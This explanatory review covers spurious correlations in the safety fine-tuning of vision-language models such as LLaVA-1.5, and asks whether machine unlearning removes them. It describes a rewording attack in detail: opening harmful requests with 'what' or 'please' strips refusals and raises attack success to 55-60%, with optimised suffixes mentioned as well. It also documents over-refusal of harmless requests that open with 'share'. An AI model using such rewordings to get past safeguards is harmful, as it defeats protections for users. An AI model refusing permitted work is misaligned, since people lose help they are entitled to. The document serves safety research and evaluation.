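# Spurious correlations in the safety fine-tuning of vision-language models, and whether machine unlearning removes them

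## Vision-language models, safety fine-tuning and spurious correlations

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. Developers often give these models safety fine-tuning, which is further training meant to make them decline harmful requests. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) examined LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied VLM, after fine-tuning on a safety dataset called VLGuard, and found that its refusals could depend on a single word. The model answers when a user asks about the drink in a harmless picture with a question that begins with "What", but refuses when the user requests the same information about the same picture by writing "Share the drink type in the image".

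Chen and colleagues also found the opposite failure, in which the model refuses some harmful requests as originally worded but answers them when they are reworded to begin with "What". They attribute both failures to the fine-tuning data, where certain opening words happened to appear with refusals and others with ordinary answers.

### How an image reaches the language model

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant), which connects an existing image encoder, CLIP, to an existing language model, Vicuna. CLIP turns a picture into a grid of feature vectors, and a small trainable component called a projector maps each vector into the space where the language model represents words. In the original version, the projector is a single matrix W, so the image features Z become word-like vectors H = W·Z. LLaVA-1.5 (*Improved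 Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a two-layer network instead and accepts images of 336 by 336 pixels. Each picture then becomes a 24 by 24 grid of 576 vectors (*Imp*, 2024). The model joins these to the vectors for the words of the question and generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

Training runs in two stages. For the original LLaVA, the first stage used about 595,000 captioned images and adjusted only the projector, so that image vectors aligned with the language model's existing vocabulary. The second stage adjusted the projector and the language model together on 158,000 examples, each pairing an image and an instruction about it with a suitable answer. LLaVA-1.5 used 665,000 examples in this stage. The image encoder stays fixed throughout. Only the answer tokens count towards the loss, the quantity that training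 reduces, so the model learns to produce a given answer after a given image and instruction.

This second stage, visual instruction tuning, matters for safety because it changes the weights of a language model that had already learned to refuse some requests. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) measured the effect by giving the same text-only prompts to Vicuna and to the LLaVA model built on it. One of their tests, XSTest, contains 200 harmful questions and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The 7-billion-parameter Vicuna answered 9.5% of the harmful questions and LLaVA answered 26.5%. LLaVA also answered more of the harmless ones, 91.2% against 74.0%. Visual training had made the model more compliant in general, with no sign that it had become better at distinguishing harmful questions from harmless ones.

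Some of the damage came from unsafe samples in the training data. An automatic filter flagged 247 of them among LLaVA's instructions, and Zong and colleagues suspected that it had missed others. When they retrained the model without the flagged samples, it still answered 22.5% of the harmful questions, more than twice Vicuna's share. The samples the filter missed may explain some of these answers, but the result suggests that even benign instruction data can make a model refuse less often.

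Images bring a further difficulty in how the model represents their content. In an analysis that begins with another VLM, Qwen2-VL, *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) reports that visual signs of danger fall outside the region where the language model represents unsafe content, and that they weaken further from layer to layer. It concludes that the language model still has the relevant safety knowledge but the image pathway does not trigger it. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) summarises earlier work with a similar finding. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, also describe inputs that look benign separately but cause harmful behaviour together.

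Text-only safety fine-tuning does little to stop a vision-language model from answering harmful instructions that come with an image. When Zong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on a text-only safety dataset, the share of harmful text instructions it answered fell from 6.45% to zero. When the harmful instructions were accompanied by a harmless picture, the share fell only from 87.46% to 85.13%. This difference is the reason to use safety datasets that pair images with questions.

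### The training objective

Chen and colleagues write safety fine-tuning as one minimisation problem:

minimise over θ:  ℓᵤ(θ; Dᵤ) + γ · ℓᵣ(θ; Dᵣ)

θ stands for the model's adjustable weights. Dᵤ is a set of harmful image–question pairs, usually with a safe reply for the model to imitate. Dᵣ, the retain set, contains harmless pairs or ordinary training data on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. Each loss ℓ measures how far the model is from the desired behaviour on the corresponding set. The coefficient γ ≥ 0 sets how much the retained examples count relative to the unsafe ones. If γ is zero and every unsafe example has a refusal as its target, a model that refuses everything is an optimal solution.

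In supervised fine-tuning, ℓᵤ is usually the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model gives higher probability to each successive token of the target reply. No term in the formula measures harm. When the target reply is a refusal, training rewards the model equally whether it refuses because of the request's dangerous content or because of phrasing that dangerous requests in the dataset share.

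The results of Zong and colleagues' experiments depended heavily on the retained examples. The table gives the share of XSTest questions that each 7-billion-parameter model answered.

| Model | Harmful questions answered | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna (language model only) | 9.5% | 74.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 26.5% | 91.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 fine-tuned on VLGuard alone | 0.0% | 41.6% |
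| LLaVA-1.5 fine-tuned on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary LLaVA samples | 6.0% | 80.8% |

VLGuard includes harmless examples, but the model still refused more than half of the harmless questions after training on VLGuard alone. Adding ordinary samples to the training data eliminated most of these refusals but led to a few more harmful answers.

### VLGuard and SPA-VL

VLGuard is a small dataset, with 2,000 training images. Zong and colleagues collected the images from five existing datasets, which cover private photographs, hateful memes, political memes, harmful objects and deceptive advertisements. They gave each image to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, with the same prompt. If GPT-4V judged the image harmful, it wrote one instruction about it, a refusal and an explanation of the danger. If it judged the image harmless, it wrote a safe question with an answer, and a second question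 that OpenAI's usage policy would forbid it to answer, with a refusal.

The resulting dataset has about 3,000 instruction–response pairs. The main text gives 977 harmful and 1,023 safe images, while a table in the appendix has these figures reversed. Either way, there are 2,000 refusals and roughly 1,000 ordinary answers, because every image contributes exactly one refusal and only the safe images also contribute an answer.

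Zong and colleagues used VLGuard in two ways. In post-hoc fine-tuning, they trained a finished VLM on VLGuard plus 5,000 ordinary samples. In mixed fine-tuning, they added VLGuard to the model's original instruction data, where it made up about 0.3% of the total. Both worked extremely well on VLGuard's own test images, and results like these gave simple fine-tuning its good reputation. After post-hoc training, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 0.90% of harmful questions about harmless pictures, down from 87.46%, and 0.23% of the instructions attached to harmful pictures, down from 72.62%. The training took less than an hour on two GPUs.

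*SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is far larger, with 100,788 samples, 93,258 of them for training. It also has a different form: each sample consists of a question, an image, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The researchers searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images, for pictures matching 53 subcategories of harm. Google's Gemini models wrote three prompts per image: an easy question, a harder question and a harder statement. Twelve VLMs supplied the answers. For each prompt, GPT-4V compared two answers for harmlessness and helpfulness, judging each pair twice with the order swapped to guard against a preference for whichever came first.

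Such data suit preference training, which makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Zhang and colleagues used two standard methods, direct preference optimization (DPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). Both fit the objective above with a different choice of ℓᵤ.

The chosen answer in SPA-VL is the better of two and need not be a refusal. An automatic safety classifier rated 11.7% of the chosen answers in the training set unsafe, against 42.23% of the rejected ones. It rated only about half of the questions unsafe. Chen and colleagues simplify this mixture when they describe SPA-VL as selecting rejection-based answers for unsafe queries. In VLGuard, a harmful request always leads to a refusal, so a stray cue in those requests is consistently paired with refusal. The pairing is less consistent in SPA-VL, and any shortcut learned from it may look different.

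### From correlation to shortcut

The terms for this problem come from image classification. A core feature is the part of the input that is relevant to the right answer. In safety training, it is the part relevant to whether the request is harmful. A spurious correlation is a link in the training data between the right response and a feature that is not relevant to it. A shortcut is a decision rule the model learns that relies on such a link.

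Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds in which the bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, placing 95% of the waterbirds over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 showed a waterbird on land. A standard network fitted the training images perfectly and reached 97.3% accuracy on test images weighted to match the training proportions, but its accuracy was 60.0% on the combination of bird and background it handled worst.

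The same thing happens with text. In a common training set for judging whether one sentence contradicts another, "never" and "nothing" are strong hints of a contradiction, because the people who wrote the contradictions often used negations. Sagawa and colleagues trained a language model on this task, and it scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% on its worst group.

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) propose that a large network may classify birds by their background because this requires less memorising. A model large enough to fit every training example can do so by learning to recognise the birds, or by learning the background and memorising the exceptions, where the background doesn't match the label. When exceptions are few, the second solution requires less memorising. In simulations, they varied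 the fraction of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label and how clearly that feature shows compared with the core feature. Large models did worst on the exceptions when both were high. When exceptions were as common as regular cases, increasing model size no longer hurt performance on them. These simulations gave extra weight to the rare groups during training. Under ordinary training, models of every size did badly on the rare groups in their image datasets.

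The order in which a network learns features also matters. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that early in training a network learns a frequent and strong spurious feature faster than the core feature. In its tests on Waterbirds, a network fit the background first.

Chen and colleagues apply the same account to refusals. The label becomes "refuse" or "answer", the opening word replaces the background, and words that carry the content of the request, such as "crime", replace the bird. Harmless requests beginning with "Share" and harmful requests beginning with "What" could correct the shortcut, but in VLGuard "Share" opens only unsafe queries. The analogy is limited because Sagawa and colleagues studied classifiers with a handful of labels, whereas a VLM writes free text. Still, a model with seven billion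 parameters has ample capacity to fit 3,000 pairs using whichever cues are easiest to learn.

Calling a feature spurious is a judgement about the world outside the dataset. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), a study of models whose refusals shift when a user attaches an image, concedes that people may attach images more often in sensitive situations, which would make an attached image weak evidence of risk. The opening word of a request is more clearly spurious, since a user can usually change it without changing what the request is for.

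This kind of shortcut is hard to detect with a standard test. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, in a regression model, relying on a spurious feature can improve performance on data that resemble the training set. VLGuard's training and test images come from the same five sources, and their questions come from the same procedure. A model that had learned to recognize phrasing instead of harm could therefore score almost as well on that test as one that had learned to recognize harm.

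### Two errors and two rates

A model that has learned a refusal shortcut can make two kinds of error. It may answer a harmful request because the request contains a cue that appeared with ordinary answers in training, or refuse a harmless one because it contains a cue that appeared with refusals. The second error is over-refusal, which Chen and colleagues call "over-prudence".

Over-refusal in a fine-tuned VLM may indicate a safety problem, although people often attribute it to excess caution. Excess caution would explain over-refusal in a model that judges harm reasonably well but has a low threshold for refusing, and such a model would comply with few harmful requests. A model that relies on a shortcut can both refuse harmless requests and comply with harmful ones, and moving its threshold reduces one error while increasing the other.

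Researchers measure the first error with the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get an answer judged unsafe. The term applies even when nobody has altered the request to get past the model. Chen and colleagues set aside refusals, then use another VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, to judge whether each remaining response is relevant to the request. They count every relevant response as unsafe. When they try several rewordings of one request, they count a success if any of the responses is unsafe. Zong and colleagues use a cruder rule for their main results, counting any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so the two papers' percentages are not directly comparable.

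For over-refusal the measure is the refusal rate (RR), the share of requests that the model declines. On harmless requests, lower is better.

Under Chen and colleagues' definitions, a response that neither refuses nor addresses the request does not raise either rate. A model that produced nonsense for every input would therefore score a perfect 0% on both, so they also report accuracy on ordinary visual question-answering tests, which such a model would fail.

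As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose machine unlearning, which is training that tries to remove the influence of chosen data or knowledge while keeping other abilities. They keep the objective above but replace ℓᵤ with a loss from one of two existing methods, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) or negative preference optimization (NPO). Neither method uses refusals as training targets, so they reason that the training cannot tie an opening word to a refusal.

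## Which words go with refusal in the training data

### Opening words in VLGuard and SPA-VL

To find the source of the two failures, Chen and colleagues counted the opening words of the training queries. In VLGuard, "what" opens more than 80% of the safe queries. "Share" occurs only in unsafe queries, and "can" is also closely tied to refusal. The paper also reports that "share" leads to a refusal more than half the time. This is puzzling because every unsafe query in VLGuard has a refusal as its response, so a word that occurs only in unsafe queries should always lead to one.

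"What" is also the most common opening word in SPA-VL, but there it opens both refused and answered queries. The SPA-VL chart pools all the queries, so it shows how common each opening is but not how often it goes with refusal, which is needed to establish a correlation. The paper is also inconsistent, since its main text associates "what" in SPA-VL with unsafe answers, while its appendix describes the word as a cue for refusal.

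The gap in VLGuard may come from the prompt that produced the data. Zong and colleagues asked GPT-4V for a question when the response would be an answer, and for a "question or instruction" when it would be a refusal. Queries that open with "share" are instructions, which only the prompt for refused queries asked for. This explanation is an inference from the prompt's wording, and Zong and colleagues did not test it. Other surface features differ less. For example, on harmless pictures, the safe queries average 12.0 words and the refused ones 13.6.

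The opening words in SPA-VL have a similar origin. Zhang and colleagues note that Gemini's easy questions typically start with "what" or "how". They added the harder questions and statements partly because the easy ones lacked variety.

Text-only training data show the same narrowness. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, classified the last sentence of each English user prompt in the post-training data of three open model families, Olmo-3, Apertus and Tulu-3. Between 59% and 87% of the prompts were commands, depending on the dataset and the training stage. They did not separate refused prompts from answered ones, so their count shows which phrasings are rare in training, which is weaker evidence than a link between a phrasing and refusal.

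*When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) audits data for guard models, the classifiers that screen other models' inputs and outputs. In the WildGuardMix dataset, it found that all 10,651 refusals among the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful". Those labels may well be right, but with no refusals labeled harmful, the data would not correct a guard that had learned to look for apologetic wording. A second dataset, GR-Train, has 114 refusals labeled harmful out of 19,750.

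### A rule that reads one word

How well the first word predicts refusal in VLGuard depends on how many unsafe queries also begin with "what", and Chen and colleagues' text gives no percentage for that. An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a training set has 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe queries, with these openings:

| | Opens with "what" | Opens with another word |
|---|---|---|
| Safe queries | 800 | 200 |
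| Unsafe queries | 100 | 900 |

A rule that answers queries beginning with "what" and refuses all others is correct for 800 safe and 900 unsafe queries, or 85% of the total, without using the rest of the request or the image. Refusing every query would be correct 50% of the time. The rule wrongly refuses 200 safe queries and answers 100 unsafe ones.

The rule also does well on cross-entropy, the loss that supervised fine-tuning reduces. If each reply is treated as a single choice between refusing and answering, a model that gives refusal a probability of one half on every query has an average loss of ln 2, about 0.693. A model that uses only the first word of the query gets its lowest loss with a refusal probability of 1/9 after "what" and 9/11 after anything else. That loss is about 0.418, which is 40% lower.

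### Why training picks up the rule

Gradient training repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and it nudges hardest where the loss falls fastest. The invented data set shows how this can favour the first word even though the content of the request is the better guide. Let the model compute the probability of refusal as

p = σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The feature x₁ is −1 if the query opens with "what" and +1 otherwise. The feature x₂ represents harm, with the value +s for an unsafe query and −s for a safe one. The number s measures how clearly the model's existing internal features show the harm.

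All weights start at zero, so p is one half for every example. Training changes each weight in proportion to the average of (y − p)·x, where y is 1 if the right response is a refusal and 0 if it is an answer. This average is 0.35 for the first word and 0.5s for harm. The harm weight therefore grows faster if harm is as easy to see as the first word (s = 1), but the first-word weight grows faster if s is below 0.7.

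In a real VLM, the first word is a single token near the start of the question, while harm can depend on several words together or on how they relate to a picture. The value of s may be high for harm stated openly in the text, because the underlying language model had already learned to refuse some such requests, but it is probably much lower for harm that only the picture reveals.

The shortcut then slows the learning of the core feature. Once b and w₁ have settled at their best values for the first word alone, the model's errors on most queries are small, and the pull on the harm weight has fallen from 0.5s to about 0.25s. Half of what remains comes from the 300 queries that break the rule, which make up only 15% of the data. With enough training, this simple model would eventually rely mainly on harm, since only harm gets the exceptions right, but safety fine-tuning is brief. Zong and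 colleagues' post-hoc training of LLaVA-1.5 made three passes over the data. A large network can also memorise the exceptions, as Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues proposed for birds and backgrounds, and then the pull towards the core feature fades before the model has learned it well.

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varied the strength of the correlation while training small text models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. Models trained with stronger correlations gave that answer less often when they should have.

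A model with a shortcut may still have learned something about harm. Klerings and colleagues trained a simple classifier on language models' internal activations, using only requests phrased as commands. It separated harmful from benign requests with a modest accuracy of about 70%, where guessing would give 50%, and did about as well on seven other grammatical forms.

In one small model, Gemma-2 2B, amplifying an internal feature associated with commands made the model refuse every harmful request it had previously answered. It also refused roughly half to two-thirds of the benign requests it had answered, which resembled harmful ones. Amplifying random features instead made it refuse about 18% of the harmful requests it had answered. Refusal in this model seems to depend on harm and sentence form together.

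Good performance on a new kind of harm doesn't show which feature a model learned. Zong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on a 500-image sample of VLGuard with all privacy examples removed, and the attack success rate on harmful privacy images still fell to zero. They took this as evidence that safety training generalises to unseen categories. But the queries for every category came from the same prompt, so a model that had learned VLGuard's phrasing would have refused the privacy queries too.

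### When the text gives away the picture

Besides checking for cues in opening words, audits can test whether a model needs the picture at all. In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to explain the surprising earlier finding that safety training on text alone could protect a VLM about as well as training on images and text. They suspected that the questions in common safety tests described the danger in the image, and called this visual safety information leakage. For instance, a model does not need the accompanying picture of gambling to refuse a question about setting up an online gambling site.

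The leaked words are related to harm, unlike an opening word such as "share". The shortcut here is to judge the text and ignore the image, which works unless the danger is only in the image.

To measure leakage, Hu and colleagues had a safety classifier, LlamaGuard3-11B-Vision, judge each item twice, once with the image and once as text alone. In SafeBench, the classifier flagged 54.80% of items as unsafe with the image and 54.40% both times. The corresponding figures were 65.36% and 65.00% for JailbreakV, 30.91% and 30.00% for Harmbench-mm, and 91.35% and 91.08% for VLSafe. In each test set, fewer than 1% of items were flagged only when the image was included. However, this check cannot count unsafe items that the classifier misses. The classifier did not flag 69% of the Harmbench-mm items even with the image, and some of those may be the ones whose danger is hard to see without it.

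Hu and colleagues then built a test without the leak. GPT-4o and another VLM wrote harmful questions, some from lists of dangerous objects and situations and some from existing images. GPT-4o rewrote each question to sound harmless by itself and discarded rewrites that still leaked or had lost their meaning. An image generator made the missing images. After a final automatic filter and a manual review, 2,241 question-image pairs remained.

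The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's safety rate, the share of its responses judged safe, on two leaky test sets and on VLSBench. On VLSBench, a response counts as safe if it refuses or gives a suitable warning.

| Safety training | SafeBench | VLSafe | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.61% | 25.32% | 6.60% |
| Supervised, text only | 96.40% | 99.64% | 13.99% |
| Supervised, images and text (VLGuard) | 99.20% | 95.95% | 21.26% |

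Text-only training worked about as well as training with images on the leaky sets. Both did badly on VLSBench, though training with images did better. The same gap appeared with a stronger model, Qwen2-VL-7B, which scored 67.42% after text-only training and 78.39% after training on VLGuard. Of the commercial models, GPT-4o scored 21.43% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 49.78%. Newer systems have long since replaced these models, but the comparison between training methods is still informative.

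Every VLSBench item calls for caution, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The result also conflicts with what Zong and colleagues had found earlier on VLGuard's own test, where text-only training barely helped with harmful instructions about harmless pictures, even though the danger was in the text. The two studies used different text data and judged responses differently, so the effect of text-only training may depend heavily on which text it uses.

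*When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026), a later benchmark of everyday situations, also avoids leaking the image's information into the question. On a balanced subset of 400 items, models did worse without the image, especially on the unsafe cases, as expected if the answers depend on the image. The same check on 200 VLSBench items had given mixed results. Without the image, the safety rate of InternVL2.5-8B fell from 17.0% to 12.5%, but that of Qwen2-VL-7B rose from 16.0% to 29.5%, mostly because it refused more often.

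The broadest audit so far, *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026), found that removing one cue that gives away the label can leave another in place. It examined six benchmarks that ask whether a request is safe in a given scene. In the chat part of one of them, MSSBench, each safe scene and its unsafe counterpart come with the same question, so the text cannot reveal the answer, but image size often does. The safe pictures came from COCO, a standard photo collection, and the unsafe ones came from web searches, which returned larger files. The rule "unsafe if the longest side exceeds 640 pixels" labels 82.3% of cases correctly. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 clearly beat this rule, with 88.4%.

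HoliSafe, another benchmark, reverses this design by pairing two questions with one image. Barrios and Barrios scored 14 open models by how often they rated a random unsafe case as riskier than a random safe one, where guessing gives 0.5. The best model reached 0.914 with the image removed, and seven of the 14 scored higher without the image. The audit found no such text cue in VSCBench.

### Cues that are available and cues that models use

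An audit of this kind establishes that a shortcut is available, but not whether a given model uses it. A rule that ignores the request or the scene would score well, so a good score is poor evidence that a model has understood either. Barrios and Barrios removed the image-size cue by padding every MSSBench chat image to the same dimensions, then tested four models again. The two that had ranked the scenes best lost only 0.013 and 0.006 on the same measure, so they had made almost no use of image size, even though a rule based on it scored 82.3%.

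They may have had no chance to learn it, since a model picks up a dataset's quirks by training on it. VLGuard's opening words are a more serious concern because they are in the training data, paired with the responses the model learns to imitate. But counting those words cannot show what the model learned from them. LLaVA might refuse a query that begins with "share" because of the word, the harm in the request, or both. Separating these explanations takes an experiment that changes the word and keeps the request the same.

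## Controlled experiments that change one word of the question

Chen and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on LLaVA-1.5. They kept each picture in VLGuard's test set and reworded the question to begin with a chosen word. Harmful requests began with "what", which is usually paired with an answer in VLGuard, and harmless ones began with "share", which is paired with a refusal. A model that refused requests based on their harm would respond the same way to the original and reworded questions.

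In the main test, each harmful request has three rewordings that begin with "what", and the attack succeeds if any of the three responses is unsafe. Each harmless request has one rewording, which begins with "share". The 7-billion-parameter model with VLGuard mixed into its instruction data gave an unsafe answer to 1 of the 442 harmful requests (0.23%) in their original wording, and at least one unsafe answer to 243 (54.98%) after rewording. It refused 25 of the 558 harmless requests (4.48%) before rewording and 512 (91.76%) after.

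Chen and colleagues repeated the test with a 13-billion-parameter model, with post-hoc instead of mixed fine-tuning, and with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. All eight combinations showed the same pattern. Before rewording, none had an attack success rate above 1.6% or refused more than 5% of harmless requests. After rewording, attack success rates ranged from 42% to 69% and refusal rates from 76% to 95%.

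The effect carries over to requests from other sources. On MM-SafetyBench, another set of harmful image–question pairs, the mixed model's attack success rate rose from 0.60% to 48.81%. On FigStep it rose from zero to 20%. FigStep's harmful requests are written in the picture itself, which may be why rewording the accompanying text had less effect. The same model refused 68.68% of SPA-VL's harmless requests in their original wording and 98.87% after the change to "share". LLaVA-1.5 without safety training refused 14.72% of the originals.

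### Rewording and repeated tries

Rewording also changes the answers of a model without safety training. The table gives attack success rates on VLGuard's harmful requests for four 7-billion-parameter models. Chen and colleagues made the filtered model by removing unsafe samples from LLaVA's training data, without adding refusals.

| Model | Original wording | One rewording | Best of three rewordings |
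|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, no safety training | 64.25% | 74.43% | 90.27% |
| LLaVA-1.5, filtered data | 65.66% | 74.66% | 90.72% |
| Mixed fine-tuning on VLGuard | 0.23% | 24.66% | 54.98% |
| Post-hoc fine-tuning on VLGuard | 0.23% | 25.34% | 46.83% |

The untuned model's rate rises from 64.25% to 90.27%, so part of the increase in the fine-tuned models may have nothing to do with a learned cue. One reason is that three rewordings give a model three chances to fail. If each rewording succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of K rewordings succeeds is

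1 − (1 − p)^K

For the mixed model, p = 0.2466 and K = 3 give 57.2%, close to the measured 54.98%. More than half of the rise from 0.23% therefore comes from the extra tries. The close match suggests that success depended more on the rewording than on the request, since further tries would not raise the rate if the model always answered some requests and always refused the rest. With more rewordings, the measured rate approached 90%.

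Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out when researchers can compare attack success rates. Their first condition is that the two rates estimate comparable quantities. They give the example of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. That comparison would not be meaningful even with a large sample. The success rate for one original query differs in a similar way from the success rate for the best of three rewordings.

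The results for a single rewording avoid this problem. The mixed model's rate rose by about 24 percentage points and the untuned model's by 10, for different reasons. In the untuned model, irrelevant responses fell from 30.09% to 21.95%, while refusals fell only from 5.66% to 3.62%, so most of the increase came from on-topic answers replacing off-topic ones. The mixed model refused 99.77% of the original requests and gave no irrelevant responses to them. After one rewording it refused 70.14%, so its whole increase came from lost refusals.

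The untuned model is still a poor control for lost refusals, because it refused few requests to begin with. Its refusals fell from 25 to 16, a larger proportional drop than the mixed model's fall from 441 to 310, although such small counts are unreliable. The comparison alone can't rule out that a "what" question makes refusal less likely whatever the training data.

For one rewording, Chen and colleagues report the mixed model's result as 29% in the text but 24.66% in the table. In the table, 70.14% of responses were refusals, and the other 29.86% include 5.20% that were irrelevant. The figure in the text may therefore count every response that was not a refusal as a success, but Chen and colleagues do not explain the difference.

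The evidence from harmless requests is easier to interpret because each request was reworded only once. Repeated tries therefore cannot explain why the VLGuard-trained model's refusal rate rose from 4.48% to 91.76%. The untuned model refused 0.36% of the harmless requests both before and after the change to "share", and so did the model trained on filtered data. Beginning a question with "share" therefore causes LLaVA-1.5 to refuse after training on VLGuard, but not before.

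### What the judge counts as unsafe

The attack success rate also depends on Chen and colleagues' judge, Qwen2.5-VL, which rates relevance and quality but not harm. A relevant answer would count as a success even if it contained nothing dangerous, as would a good answer to a rewording that had softened the original request.

Chouldechova and colleagues' second condition for comparing rates covers this kind of problem. They distinguish the criterion researchers care about, such as whether a response breaks a stated safety policy, from the judge used to approximate it, which is often highly imperfect. Here the judge measures whether the model engaged with the request, so the rise to 54.98% is stronger evidence about how often the model stopped refusing than about how much dangerous material it produced.

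The loss of refusals is the more relevant result for the question of shortcuts. VLGuard trained the model to refuse these requests, and the model refused almost all of them in their original wording. Answering a reworded request is a failure of that training if the request is still harmful, even when the answer happens to be harmless, but it is correct if the rewording removed the harm. To separate these cases, people or a judge that looks for harm would need to check the reworded requests themselves.

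### Isolating the opening word

Something other than the changed first word might explain why the reworded requests were no longer refused. Chen and colleagues therefore also tried rewordings of the harmful requests that did not begin with "what", and report that these remained ineffective against the mixed model. This is the most useful control for harmful requests because it uses the same fine-tuned model and separates the effect of opening with "what" from the effect of rewording in general.

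Another comparison suggests that repeated tries are not enough either. Chen and colleagues attached a 20-token string, optimised to make a model comply, to the harmful requests. With three tries, the mixed model's attack success rate reached only 5.54%, about a tenth of the rate for the "what" rewordings. But they had optimised the string on the untuned LLaVA-1.5, using a single image and question. A string optimised on the mixed model might have done better, so the comparison is weak evidence about which type of attack is stronger.

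Chen and colleagues then replaced one token of a query with a blank placeholder, without rewording the rest, and measured the change in the probability that the mixed model would refuse. Blanking "what" at the start of harmful queries sharply raised that probability, and blanking "share" at the start of harmless queries lowered it. Since the other words stayed the same, the missing word must account for the difference.

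The effect may instead come from the word's grammatical role. Blanking "share" removes the verb that makes the sentence a command, and blanking "what" removes the word that makes it a question. The model could have learned to refuse commands and answer questions, without being especially sensitive to either word. That would still be a shortcut, since neither form makes a request harmful, but it would affect many more requests. Testing other opening words could help separate the two explanations. "Can", for instance, often opens questions but is associated with refusal in VLGuard.

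The results barely changed when Chen and colleagues added random noise to the images, blurred them or altered their colours, so differences in sharpness or colour between VLGuard's image sources probably don't explain them. With the altered images, the mixed model's attack success rate after rewording was between 54.08% and 54.75%, compared with 54.98% with the original images. Its refusal rate on reworded harmless requests was between 90.86% and 91.22%, compared with 91.76%.

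Chen and colleagues conclude that the spurious correlations are "persistent and modality-invariant", but this test does not fully support that conclusion, because noise and blur leave the subject of a picture recognisable. The results show that the effect of the opening word does not depend on fine visual detail, but the model may still use what the picture depicts. Replacing a harmless picture with a harmful one, while keeping the same question, would test that.

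### The opposite effect after training on SPA-VL

Whether "what" makes a model more or less willing to answer seems to depend on the data the model was trained on. Chen and colleagues' appendix reports that the word made a LLaVA-1.5 model refuse more often after preference training on SPA-VL with PPO. When they reworded harmless requests to begin with "what", the refusal rate rose from about 39% to nearly 79% with one rewording, and to around 90% with more.

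The word used for harmful requests was "please", which rarely opens a query in SPA-VL. The attack success rate rose from about 12% to nearly 30% with one rewording and eventually passed 60%.

The reversal is good evidence against a fixed effect of the word "what", since both models started from LLaVA-1.5. It is weaker evidence for Chen and colleagues' explanation. They propose that "what" is so frequent in SPA-VL that preference training teaches the model to associate it with refusal, while the rare "please" disrupts the phrasing patterns the model has learned. But frequency alone does not create an association with refusal, and a rare word has little chance to become correlated with either response. The result for "please" looks more like safety training failing on unfamiliar phrasing, which is related to spurious correlation but is a different problem.

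The result for "what" is also hard to interpret because many of the harmless test questions probably began with "what" before rewording. For those questions, something other than the opening word must have changed the response. The two models differ in training method as well as data, since one learned by imitating refusals and the other through preference training.

### Retraining with matched examples

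The most direct causal test would be to train LLaVA-1.5 in the same way on a version of VLGuard in which "what" and "share" each open harmful and harmless queries equally often, then repeat the rewordings. If the opening word no longer mattered, its correlation with refusal in the original data would be the likely cause of the earlier effect. Chen and colleagues' ICLR 2026 paper does not include this test.

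The nearest equivalent comes from text-only language models. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, studied what a model learns from the harmless parts of harmful requests. A request for help with a fraudulent video, for example, also contains an ordinary request for help with a video. They had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training query to remove the harm and keep everything else. They gave these harmless versions to a Llama 3 variant that initially refused very little, both before and after training it to refuse the harmful originals.

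Before training, the model refused 3.63% of the harmless versions. After training with harmless examples given 80% of the weight in the loss, it refused 71.37%. Xue and colleagues also made looser paraphrases that dropped some of the original details. The model refused 45.38% of the loosest ones, so refusals became less common as the wording moved away from the harmful originals. Training on refusals alone made the model refuse every harmless version, but this result is less informative because that training never penalises refusing.

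Xue and colleagues then changed the harmless half of the training data. They trained one model on about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a widely used general dataset, and another on 248 examples based on the harmless versions, paired with helpful answers. The table compares both with the model before training. Koala contains ordinary user questions, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, the hard OR-Bench set contains harmless requests that models often refuse, and SORRY-Bench contains harmful requests.

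| Test | Before training | Alpaca examples | Matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala, refused | 5.00% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| GSM8K, refused | 0.00% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| OR-Bench hard set, refused | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| SORRY-Bench, attack success rate | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |

The matched examples prevented most of the needless refusals on ordinary questions and mathematics, but also led to more answers to harmful requests. Close matching was important, because refusals on Koala rose again to between 54% and 61% when Xue and colleagues built the harmless examples from looser paraphrases.

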